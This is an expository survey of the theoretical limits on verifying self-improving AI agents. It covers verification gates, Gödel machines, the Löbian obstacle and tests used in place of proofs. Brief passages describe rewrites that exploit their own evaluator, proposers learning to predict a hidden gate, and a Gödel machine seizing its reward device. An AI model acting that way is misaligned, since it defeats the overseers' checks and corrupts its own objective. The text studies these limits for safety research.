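Suppose that a gate V is both sound and complete for the score in the main example.

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. For any program e, let f(e) be a program that runs V on the pair (p, e). It outputs 0 if V accepts e and 1 if V rejects e.
3. By the recursion theorem, some program q computes the same thing as f(q). On input 0, q therefore outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects q.
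4. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0. The rewrite is not an improvement, so V is not sound.
5. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1. The rewrite is an improvement, so V is not complete.

This is Theorem 1 of Moser and colleagues. The candidate q always halts, because V does, so anyone can find its score by running it. V cannot do the same, because if it waited for q to finish, q would be waiting for V, and neither would halt. Another gate may judge q correctly, but it will fail on some other candidate.

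The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided some possible behaviour scores higher than another. Expected reward over a fixed number of steps is one such score. If every program had the same score, no rewrite would be an improvement, so a gate that rejected everything would be sound and complete.

### What this adds to Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, being better than p is a non-trivial property of what q computes, so no program can decide it. They argue that their proof goes further by constructing a specific candidate on which the gate fails, whereas Rice's theorem establishes only that no decision procedure exists.

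This difference is smaller than it looks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves Rice's theorem in the standard way, from the halting problem. The same method works here with a program r(x, w) that runs x on w and then outputs 1. Since r(x, w) improves on p exactly when x halts on w, a sound and complete gate would solve the halting problem. If the gate replaces the supposed halting decider in the usual halting proof, that proof's program D yields a candidate, r(D, D), that runs forever if accepted and outputs 1 if rejected. The standard proof therefore also produces a candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it. The recursion theorem gives a neater candidate, which halts in both cases.

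Moser and colleagues also read the candidate as a model of evaluator hacking, in which a proposed rewrite exploits the procedure that evaluates it. This reading is useful, but the theorem does not show how often real proposals behave this way.

### Searching for one improvement

A searcher, unlike a gate, doesn't have to judge every candidate. It reads the current program p and the code of a generator that produces an endless list of proposals. It must halt and either return one proposal from the list or report that it found no improvement. Moser and colleagues call a searcher sound if everything it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it always returns something when the list contains an improvement.

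Their Theorem 2 is that no searcher is both sound and weakly complete for every generator. For any searcher S, the recursion theorem provides a generator whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. On input 0, q runs S on this same generator and outputs 0 if S returns q, and 1 otherwise. If S returns q, then q is not an improvement and S is unsound. If S does not return q, then q is the only improvement proposed, so S violates weak completeness if it reports no improvement and soundness if it returns a copy of p.

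This result follows directly from the halting problem, although Moser and colleagues present it as going further than Rice's theorem, which isn't about searching. If the list consists of r(x, w) followed by copies of p, a sound and weakly complete searcher has to return r(x, w) if x halts on w and report no improvement if x doesn't halt, so the searcher would solve the halting problem.

Dividing the work among several agents does not help. Moser and colleagues treat the proposer, the reviewer and the program that passes messages between them as one program. The theorem then applies if replacing the proposer alone can turn failure into success.

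### Randomised, hidden and stateful gates

Suppose a gate may toss coins and only has to be right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If it halts whatever the coins show, then it has only finitely many possible sequences of tosses for any given pair. A deterministic program can run the gate on every sequence, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if this is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete gate without coins, which Theorem 1 rules out. Moser and colleagues cite a 1956 result by de Leeuw and colleagues that extends this conclusion to gates that need only halt with probability 1.

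Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate still exists, so the general guarantee still fails. Secrecy may also become less effective over time, because a proposer with access to the gate's past decisions can learn to predict new ones.

At any given moment, some candidate also defeats a gate that stores earlier candidates and changes its standards, because the gate with its current memory held fixed is an ordinary gate.

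Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a person because they assume, without proof, that such a gate is not a computable procedure. As with a predictor that takes outside advice, the limit would still apply if a program could reproduce the person's verdicts. If no program could, that would not be evidence that the verdicts were correct. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, similarly points out that the undecidability of the halting problem does not show that people can solve it, or that every useful improvement needs a person.

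### Limits that restore the guarantees

A searcher can be both sound and weakly complete if the score has a time limit. Let a program's bounded score be 1 if the program outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. Their searcher then works as follows.

1. Run the current program for up to T steps to find its bounded score.
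2. Generate the proposals one at a time, and skip any that takes too long to generate.
3. Run each proposal for up to T steps, and return the first one with a higher bounded score than the current program.
4. If the limit on the number of proposals is reached, report that there is no improvement.

Every step of this procedure ends. With limits of a million steps for running a program, a million for generating a proposal, and 100 proposals, the searcher simulates at most 201 million steps. The limits can depend on the current program and the generator, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts.

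The self-referring candidate is harmless here because it runs out of time. Suppose q is the first proposal, runs this searcher, and finishes within T steps. The searcher would have to simulate q until q finished, which takes at least as many steps as q itself. But q also has to carry out the rest of the search, so it would take more steps than it takes, which is a contradiction. So q cannot finish within T steps, its bounded score is 0, and the searcher correctly does not return it.

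Without a time limit, however, q eventually detects that the searcher did not return it and outputs 1. By the true score, q is an improvement that the searcher missed. The time limit makes the guarantees possible by replacing the true score with a time-limited one, so what can be guaranteed about the true score is still limited.

The same approach works for an agent that interacts with an environment, but Moser and colleagues require finitely many actions and observations, a computing limit for each step, and computable rational probabilities and rewards, in addition to a fixed number of interactions. A program can then calculate the expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are about a million histories. If the probabilities or rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, the program can still approximate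 the expected rewards of two agents, but it cannot always determine whether one is strictly higher. It can safely accept a rewrite only when the approximations prove that the new agent's expected reward is higher.

### Accepted updates that lower the true score

A gate can be sound and complete for the bounded score and still make the agent worse by the true score. To show this, Moser and colleagues extend both scores to several tasks. The true score is the number of tasks on which the program eventually outputs 1, and the bounded score is the number on which it does so within T steps.

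With four tasks, the construction has three programs. In the table, "fast" means the program outputs 1 within the time limit, "slow" means it waits until after the limit to output 1, and "fails" means it outputs 0.

| | Original program | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | slow | fast | fast |
| Task 2 | slow | slow | fast |
| Task 3 | slow | slow | fails |
| Task 4 | slow | fails | fails |
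| Bounded score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True score | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The gate accepts both updates because each one raises the bounded score, but afterward the agent can solve only half the tasks it could solve at the start. None of the programs refers to the gate or to itself, so the losses don't come from the diagonal construction.

This decline cannot continue indefinitely, because any task solved within the limit also counts toward the true score, so the true score is never below the bounded one. A third accepted update would raise the bounded score to at least 3, so the true score would also have to rise to at least 3. But a single update can lower the true score by more than the two in the table. For example, a program that solves task 1 quickly and fails the other three raises the bounded score from 0 to 1 and lowers the true score from 4 to 1.

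If nobody would wait longer than T steps for an answer, the bounded score measures what users care about, and the lower true score is not a real loss. If users would wait longer, Moser and colleagues suggest testing the agent from time to time with a longer limit. In the example, a limit of 2T would show that the original program solves all four tasks, provided T is more than a few steps. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

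### When a learner can stop using its teacher

Lu studies a related decision. A learner asks a teacher questions, writes its own solver, and then must decide when it no longer needs the teacher. The learner may rewrite the part of itself that chooses the questions.

This decision can be easy if the learner knows enough about the task. In one of Lu's examples, the correct answer for a whole number depends only on the sum of some of its last three binary digits. The answer is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. There are eight possible rules, one for each subset of the three digits. Suppose the true rule uses the last two digits, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. The teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. But the rule that uses only the first of the three digits gives the same answers for these numbers, and the two rules give different answers for 1.

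The third question was useless because, under every rule, the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6. If the learner asks about 1 instead, only the true rule fits all three answers, and the learner can stop using the teacher with a guarantee that its solver is correct for every whole number. Lu's procedure rejects questions whose answers are already determined, so a bad rewrite of the part that chooses questions cannot make the teacher answer useless ones. The procedure never needs more than three questions, and no deterministic method can do better in the worst case, because two yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish eight rules.

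This guarantee relies on knowing that only the last three digits matter. Lu proves that no program can work out this kind of fact for every task described by a total program. For any program e, take the feature of whole numbers that is 1 for n if e halts on its own text within n steps, and 0 otherwise. One possible rule always answers 0, and the other gives the value of the feature. If e never halts, the rules are identical and the learner needs no teacher. If e halts, the rules differ, and the learner has to ask about a number for which the feature is 1.

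Suppose a learner always stopped using its teacher at some point, and never too early. Then e halts if the learner queried a number with feature value 1 before stopping, and never halts otherwise, so the learner would solve the halting problem. A learner can avoid stopping too early, but it will then sometimes keep a teacher it doesn't need.

The proof supports Lu's claim, which covers only methods that must work for arbitrary programs. A learner can still have a proof that covers its own task, as in the example with binary digits. If it knows that two candidate solvers differ somewhere, it can also test one number after another until it finds a difference. But if the solvers may be identical, the search might never end.

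Lu proves a similar limit for learners that revise their answers over time. To answer whether a program e halts, for example, a learner can output "no" until e halts and "yes" after that. It changes its answer at most once and is right in the end. But no program can find, for every sequence of answers that eventually settles, a point after which the answer will not change.

A learner that accepts a small error rate does not need an exact guarantee. Lu tested this on synthetic tasks like the one above, with 8, 12 or 16 binary digits. In one set of 600 tasks, 99 per cent of the inputs came from a restricted part of the input space and the rest from the whole space. One statistical rule was to stop using the teacher once the solver made no errors on 252 new labelled examples. This happened in 91 per cent of the tasks, and the solver's true error rate never exceeded the 2 per cent target. Another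 rule was to stop only once random examples had identified the solver exactly. This happened in only 5 per cent of tasks, because the rare inputs seldom appeared.

A learner that knew which questions to ask still needed far fewer labels. It identified the exact rule every time using an average of 12, compared with 953 for the statistical rule. Stopping when the solver's predictions no longer changed was less reliable. In another set of 600 tasks, where 10 per cent of inputs came from the whole space, this method left the learner with an error rate above 2 per cent in 193 cases.

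### Can a program certify general intelligence?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a list of requirements, such as breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness. Whether an agent meets them depends on the given distribution of tasks and resource budget. Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no program can decide which agents qualify, and concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on an agent certifying its own general intelligence.

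The proof does not establish this. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, including those that never halt, but Majumdar's certifier has to judge only agents that stay within the budget. Suppose the budget is a fixed number of steps and each observation consists of symbols from a finite alphabet. An agent can then read only a limited number of symbols, so it can behave in only finitely many ways. A program could simulate the agent on every possible sequence of symbols to find its behaviour, then look up the correct verdict in a finite table, which exists even if nobody knows its contents. The property is therefore decidable in this case, contrary to Majumdar's theorem.

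A corrected theorem might hold if the budget could grow with the task. Suppose task t has probability 1/2^t, and an agent satisfies the breadth requirement if it fails with probability at most 1/4. An agent could always fail task 2, and fail each later task t only if a program e has halted within t steps. It then satisfies the requirement exactly when e never halts, so no certifier could classify all such agents correctly. But this example depends on the agent being exactly at the threshold. A certifier allowed to give either answer for agents very close to the threshold could classify the rest by testing enough tasks.

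Majumdar's result about self-certification has a further problem because it considers a single procedure that has to be right about all agents, whereas a self-certifying agent only has to be right about itself. A self-improving agent also doesn't need a complete gate, since it can make progress with a sound one that accepts some improvements and misses others.

The paper also claims that no sound formal theory has a formula that it can prove for exactly those agents that qualify. If a theory had one, it argues, we could decide whether any agent qualifies by searching for a proof of the formula or of its negation. But the assumption only guarantees a proof when the agent qualifies. When it doesn't, there may be no proof of the negation, and the search may never end. Halting is a counterexample to the inference, because a sound theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove that a program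 halts for exactly the programs that halt, yet halting is undecidable.

### Comparison with the no-free-lunch theorem

Theorem 1 of Moser and colleagues is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often a gate fails, which depends on the candidates the proposer produces. For instance, if every proposal halts within T steps, a gate that runs each one for T steps makes no mistakes.

One gate can also be at least as good as another on every candidate and better on some, which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out for search algorithms. Let p be the program that outputs 0, and compare a gate that rejects everything with one that runs each candidate for a thousand steps and accepts it if it outputs 1. Neither gate accepts a candidate that is not an improvement, but the second accepts some that are. Raising the limit improves the gate further in the same sense, although no gate of this kind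 is complete.

The two limits also have different causes. A search algorithm lacks information about the points it hasn't queried, whereas a gate has the complete text of both programs, which determines the answer. For the score in the main example, a gate with an oracle for the halting problem could be sound and complete for ordinary programs. The same oracle would give a search algorithm no information about unseen values, as with learning from examples.

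A result about averages needs a distribution over rewrites. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) assumes one and considers gates that classify rewrites as safe or unsafe from a set of measured features. If safe and unsafe rewrites can have similar features, a gate can accept fewer unsafe rewrites only by rejecting more safe ones. For example, suppose the features of the two groups follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If a gate faces a million proposals and may accept each unsafe one with a probability of at most one in a million, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

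Scrivens considers this result closer to impossibility theorems about voting than to no-free-lunch theorems. It limits average performance but does not make all gates equal. A gate that ignored the features and accepted one rewrite in a million at random would accept unsafe rewrites at the same rate as the best gate, but it would accept only about one in a million safe ones.

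## Agents that rewrite themselves only on proof

A gate that demands a proof can accept only improvements, though no gate can do this and also accept every improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent built around such a gate. The agent can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

### How the Gödel machine works

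The machine runs in discrete time steps. Its utility at any time is normally the expected sum of its rewards from then until the end of its lifetime, but designers can choose another function, such as worst-case reward, if they can write it as a formula.

1. The starting code has two parts. One acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning program, while the other searches for proofs.
2. The code also contains axioms. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, what the starting code is, how the environment may respond, what each action costs and how to calculate utility. The usual axioms of arithmetic and probability complete the list.
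3. The proof searcher tests programs that write proofs. Such a program can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed part of the machine's state, so it cannot write an invalid proof.
4. The program also proposes a rewrite. The search succeeds when the proof ends in a *target theorem*, which states that switching to this rewrite at a given time has higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
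5. The machine checks that the given time has not yet passed, waits for it, and then hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace everything the hardware does not reserve, including the proof searcher.

The searcher divides its time so that a program that never halts cannot block the others. In phase i, a program with prior probability P gets at most 2^i × P steps. In phase 10, for example, a program with probability 1/8 gets at most 128 steps.

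Proving a target theorem doesn't require calculating either utility exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the short time the rewrite takes, whatever the exact rewards are.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another one. The proof is short because leaving the code unchanged means continuing the search, so the target theorem already covers later rewrites.

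Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 1 a day, and in ten days its proof searcher would find a rewrite that earns 3 a day. Leaving the code alone is worth 10 + 270 = 280. A rewrite that earns 2 a day but deletes the searcher is worth 200, so its target theorem is false. A rewrite that earns 2 a day and continues the search on the same schedule is worth 20 + 270 = 290, so its target theorem is true.

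The guarantee is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the starting proof searcher and the time available. The theorem does not rule out the existence of a much better program that this searcher would never find.

The theorem also needs whatever the axioms imply about utility to be true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. A consistent set of axioms can contain a false statement about the environment, for instance that a certain lever always gives a reward. The machine could then prove a false target theorem and make a harmful rewrite.

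### Schmidhuber's replies to objections

One objection is that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out universal problem solvers. Schmidhuber replies that the theorems concern only problems drawn independently from uniform distributions on finite spaces. This description is too narrow, because all algorithms also perform equally well on average under every block-uniform distribution, even if some functions are far more likely than others, and under some distributions over infinitely many functions.

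A better reply is that the Gödel machine doesn't need to break the equality. If its axioms correctly describe a block-uniform distribution, and only the number of distinct queries matters, no change to its search order is an improvement, so the machine won't make one. If its utility also counts computing time, it may still prove that a faster program is better. If the axioms include the fact that the only 1 is never at point 2, a short proof shows that the machine should query point 2 last. The machine's information about its problems comes from its axioms and observations, and the proof search only works out their consequences.

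Schmidhuber answers the objection that a rewrite's usefulness may be undecidable by saying that the machine ignores improvements it cannot prove. Undecidability can therefore make the machine miss good rewrites, but not accept bad ones. He acknowledges that, for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem.

He adds that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. This is less convincing, since people adopt many changes after a successful trial, without proof. They can also reason from axioms that the machine lacks.

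His reply about Rice's theorem is stronger. The theorem concerns functions on infinite domains, but a machine with a limited lifetime encounters only a limited number of events. If the environment is also finite and all its probabilities are known fractions, a program could in principle calculate both utilities. The practical obstacle is time, because if a proof-writing program has prior probability P, the search takes up to about 1/P times as long as running that program alone. For a program of 100 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, this factor is about 10^30.

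A third objection is that the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that assigns huge rewards. Schmidhuber replies that the machine must first prove that the replacement is useful according to its present utility function. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues also evaluates changes by its present goals.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could still tamper with its observations, for instance if it proved that it should take control of the device that sends its rewards. Schmidhuber also describes environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

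### The improvements a proof-based gate misses

Moser and colleagues give a more exact account of the drawback of requiring proofs. They consider a gate that accepts a rewrite q of a program p only if q comes with a proof, in a fixed sound system, that q scores higher than p. Checking a proof always ends, so the gate always halts, and it accepts only improvements. But it misses infinitely many of them, even when the score is simply 1 for programs that output 1 on input 0, and 0 for all others.

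1. A program can list every pair (p, q) for which the system proves that q is an improvement on p, by going through all possible proofs in order of length.
2. No program can list every pair for which this is true. Let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately, so that q is an improvement on p exactly when p never outputs 1. If a complete list existed, we could run p while watching the list, and one or the other would eventually tell us whether p ever outputs 1. This would solve the halting problem.
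3. If the gate missed only finitely many true pairs, a program could list the provable pairs and add the missing ones from a table. That would give the complete list that step 2 rules out, so the gate misses infinitely many.

In this example, the hard part is proving that the old program is bad. If p outputs 0, a record of running p and q is enough to prove any true improvement on p.

With a different score, the difficulty can lie in the new program. Suppose a program scores 1 if it never crashes and 0 if it does. If the current program crashes immediately, and the rewrite runs some program x and crashes if x halts, then the rewrite is an improvement exactly when x runs forever. No sound proof system can prove this whenever it is true, so requiring proof rules out some improvements even for this one current program.

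Stronger axioms let the agent accept more improvements, but the same argument applies to the stronger system, as long as a program can list that system's axioms. Moser and colleagues apply the result to the Gödel machine, but it holds only for an idealised version with unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many rewrites, so it can't miss infinitely many. It may still miss most of the useful ones, because their proofs are too long to find.

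### Problems with no best program

Sometimes an agent cannot reach a final, best version of itself because none exists. Schmidhuber cites the speed-up theorem, which Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For any computable amount of speed-up, there is a computable function f such that, for every program that computes f, another program computes f faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs.

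Suppose the speed-up is exponential, so that if the rival takes t steps on an input, the first program takes at least 2^t. If the first program takes 2^1000 steps on some input, the rival takes at most 1,000. The rival has its own rival, which takes at most 9 steps unless this input is an exception to the second speed-up. Running times on a single input can't keep falling forever, so every input eventually becomes an exception. But the series of programs never ends, because each one still has a rival that is faster on other inputs.

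In Blum's theorem, a single problem has no best program, whereas a diagonal result gives each agent its own bad problem. Blum later showed that, for large enough speed-ups, no program can turn every program for that problem into a faster one.

The functions in Blum's proof are artificial. The theorem rules out a fastest program for all inputs, but an agent with a limited lifetime meets only finitely many inputs, and some program has the lowest total running time on those.

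In other cases a best program exists, but no general method can find it. Compilers translate programs into machine code, and many try to make the result as small as possible. According to the full-employment theorem for compiler writers, no compiler always produces the smallest program with the same behaviour as the original.

If a perfect compiler existed, we could use it to solve the halting problem. For any program p and input x, we could give the compiler a program that silently runs p on x and then prints "done". If p never halts on x, this program behaves like a one-instruction infinite loop, so the compiler would output such a loop. Otherwise it would output a program that prints "done".

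The full employment theorem gets its joking name because compiler writers can always find more work. Every correct compiler fails to find the smallest version of some program, and someone can add that version to the compiler as a special case. The new compiler is better on that program and no worse on any other.

### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based agent also has difficulty trusting proofs it has not yet seen. Suppose it wants to build a successor that acts only after proving, in the agent's own formal system S, that its action is safe. The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, so to approve the design it needs a general principle that if S proves an action safe, the action is safe.

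Löb's theorem severely restricts this principle. If S includes basic arithmetic and proves "if S proves A, then A", then S also proves A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic arguments in mathematics, concludes that a proof system cannot establish that it is reliable about a statement unless it can already settle that statement.

To prove the theorem, write Pr(A) for "S proves A", and assume that S proves Pr(A) → A.

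1. As with programs that refer to their own text, there is a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "Pr(L) → A".
2. S can reason about its own proofs. If S proves L, then it proves Pr(L) → A. It also proves Pr(L), because it can check its proof of L, and so it proves A. All of this is provable in S, which means that S proves Pr(L) → Pr(A).
3. With the assumption, this gives Pr(L) → A, which is equivalent to L. So S proves L.
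4. S can check that proof, so it also proves Pr(L). Together with step 3, this proves A.

If A is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem also implies that S can prove the trust principle only for actions that S can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to approve each of the successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can reason for itself.

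Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a simpler case. A machine may take an action once it has verified a statement A, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in S. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that S proves A, but not that A is true. It therefore has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

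The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites cannot be destructive, because a target theorem already covers all the later changes that follow from the present one. This is correct if the machine finds a proof of that theorem, but Löb's theorem makes the proof harder to find. When a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, the rewrite's utility depends on what the searcher will accept later, and the machine cannot prove in general from its axioms that accepted rewrites are good. The problem disappears if a rewrite brings an immediate gain and does not change any later rewrites, because their effects are then the same whether or not the machine makes this one.

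### Partial solutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in 2013, in a paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors built like themselves. The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. S₁ is S₀ plus the principle that whatever S₀ proves is true, S₂ adds the same principle for S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can trust a successor that uses S₉, but the tenth successor uses S₀ and cannot trust another like itself.

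Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a way to avoid this visible decline. Every generation uses the same written theory, which contains an unspecified number, and trusts its successor's proofs only with that number reduced by one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard their solutions as partial and leave open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has only probabilities.

Weaver first considers letting the machine act on a proof that S proves A, as well as on a proof of A itself. This solves the problem with the assistant, but the machine might still prove "either A is true or S proves A" without proving either half. A seems to follow in both cases, so the machine should be able to act, but its rules don't allow it to.

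His solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that any true statement is assertible. In the example, both halves imply that A is assertible, and the machine can act on that. To avoid Löb's theorem, the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible".

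Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, the enlarged system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. This makes it reasonable to let the machine act on assertibility, at least for arithmetic. However, the system cannot include the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Confidence in the axioms of S also still has to come from outside the system.

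More recent work extends the problem beyond formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

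### Tests in place of proofs

Recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) begins with one coding agent that runs on a fixed language model. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive edits its own code, and the new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its test score is lower. In a run of about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so its score on those tasks overstated the gain. Runs without the archive, or with a fixed agent making the edits, did worse. The agents cannot rewrite the routine that manages the archive and chooses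 which agents to modify. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) introduced another successor, which improves coding agents through "comparative evolution".

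## What the halting problem rules out for a particular agent

An agent that rewrites itself, whether after a proof or after a test, is still a program, so the halting problem is relevant to it. People often draw one of two opposite conclusions from this, and both are wrong, though there is some truth behind each. The first is that a program that keeps rewriting itself escapes a theorem about fixed programs. The second is that nobody can verify a self-modifying agent, because no procedure can verify every program.

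### Simulating a program that rewrites itself

Turing's proof shows that no fixed program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. A self-modifying program might seem to avoid this limit, because it will have changed by the time someone builds the counterexample.

Lu shows why this doesn't work. Everything the agent can change, even its interpreter, counts as part of one finite text, as in the reduction to a fixed map. A fixed program can then do the following.

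1. Write down the agent's starting text together with the question.
2. Work out the next text from the current one, exactly as the agent's machine would.
3. Repeat step 2 until the agent answers, and output that answer.

This program never changes, but it gives the same answers as the agent and runs forever whenever the agent does. If a self-modifying agent could decide halting, this fixed program could too, which is impossible. The argument holds however many times the agent rewrites itself, even if that number isn't known in advance. In the earlier reduction the map could be any table, but here the fixed rule is a program, so the limits on programs apply to it.

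For any one yes-or-no question, either a version that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right. But Lu points out that choosing between them is the hard part, and the simulation includes that choice.

An agent with access to an external oracle for the halting problem could decide halting without changing its own code. But a fixed, finite body of data, such as a training set, cannot make halting decidable, because a program simulating the agent could contain the same data from the start.

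The simulation does not limit how useful rewriting can be. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers it has worked out to a table and uses a slower general method for everything else. It can answer more and more questions quickly, although a fixed program could have computed every answer.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses a similar idea to conclude that no program can intentionally produce a more intelligent one. If a program rewrites itself and then solves a problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could already solve that problem. This argument correctly limits which problems the whole process can ever solve, but it doesn't limit how fast, so the conclusion is too strong. Suppose a program has a thousand problems and needs a day for each. If it spends the first day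 writing a version that needs only a second for each, it finishes on the second day instead of after almost three years. The rewrite is clearly an improvement, even though the program could have solved every problem without it.

Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the n-th version grows no faster than log n. The starting program and the number n determine the n-th version, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits. The proof assumes that the program receives no outside data. A program with low complexity can still be highly capable, since a short program can produce a very long table of useful answers.

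### Answers that may change

A program can do more if it is allowed to revise its answer finitely many times and only has to settle on the right one eventually. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold both studied this kind of computation in 1965. By this standard, a program can solve every case of the halting problem. Lu's learner does so by guessing "does not halt" until it sees a program stop.

The learner never knows that a guess of "does not halt" is final. For example, a program might check the even numbers from 4 upward and halt at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never halts, and the guess is right from the start. But even after passing 10^18, the program could still halt at the next number, so running it can never confirm the guess.

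No computable stopping rule can remove this uncertainty in every case, because a rule that always stopped on a correct guess would solve the halting problem. For example, a rule that accepts any guess that hasn't changed for a million steps is wrong about a program that counts to two million and then halts. A stopping rule can still be reliable for a restricted class of programs.

The gain comes from the looser standard for an answer, not from self-modification, since a fixed program can revise its guesses just as well. By a classical theorem, programs can settle by revising their guesses exactly the yes-or-no questions that a program with an oracle for the halting problem could decide.

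This still doesn't cover whether a program is total, which even the oracle cannot decide in general. Suppose a program G guesses repeatedly whether a given program is total and always settles on the correct answer. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program q that, on input n, checks G's guesses about q from the n-th onward and halts at the first "not total". If G settles on "total", q runs forever on all large inputs, so it is not total. If G settles on "not total", q always finds that guess and halts, so it is total. G is wrong in both cases, so even a program that can revise its answer cannot always determine whether an arbitrary agent responds to every input.

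### Exchanging "every" and "some"

Every general verifier fails on some agent, but that agent may be different for each verifier. So it does not follow that any single agent makes every verifier fail, let alone that nobody can verify any self-modifying agent.

People have proved many things about particular programs. For example, a program that counts down from its input to zero halts on every whole number, because it subtracts 1 only that many times before it reaches zero. The halting problem does not conflict with this proof, because the proof covers only one program.

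*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) treats the halting problem as a limit on each machine, claiming that Turing machines cannot determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search forever. But the paper also uses the primes between 1 and 1,000 as an example of a decidable problem. A Turing machine that tests these numbers one by one will certainly finish, and another program could easily check a proof of this.

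*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. This is partly right for an agent that will run any program a user gives it, because no program can determine for every input whether that agent will finish. But we can still prove other things about the agent. For example, if none of the instructions it can execute changes a certain file, it will never change that file.

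*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes the same exchange in a more technical form. It considers a rule that turns each program into its next version, and a property such as halting on every input. A rewrite preserves the property if both versions have it or neither does. The paper correctly proves that, under certain conditions on the rule, no program can determine for every starting program whether the rewrite preserves the property. It then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe, and that lasting certification is possible only once the agent's behaviour has stopped changing.

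The paper's own example contradicts the first conclusion. The rule in that example produces a version that runs forever on every input except possibly 0, so the next version is never total, and anyone who knows the rule can predict this. The only undecidable part is whether the current version is total.

A different rule refutes the second conclusion. Each new version first runs the old one on input 0. If the result is 0, the new version loops forever. Otherwise, it runs the old version on the actual input and adds 1 to the output. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem, since it turns the program that always outputs 0 into one that never halts. But if the first version always outputs 1, the later versions always output 2, 3, 4 and so on. The behaviour changes with every rewrite, and a short induction proves that every version halts.

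Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that some particular agents are hard to verify. For any sound formal system, some specific programs never halt but the system cannot prove it, just as a proof-based gate misses some improvements. A stronger system may prove it, but people then need a reason to trust that system.

### When every program halts

One way to avoid the halting problem is to use a programming language in which every program halts. For example, if a language has no jumps or recursion, and its only loops have the form "repeat this k times", with k fixed before the loop begins, then no program in it can run forever.

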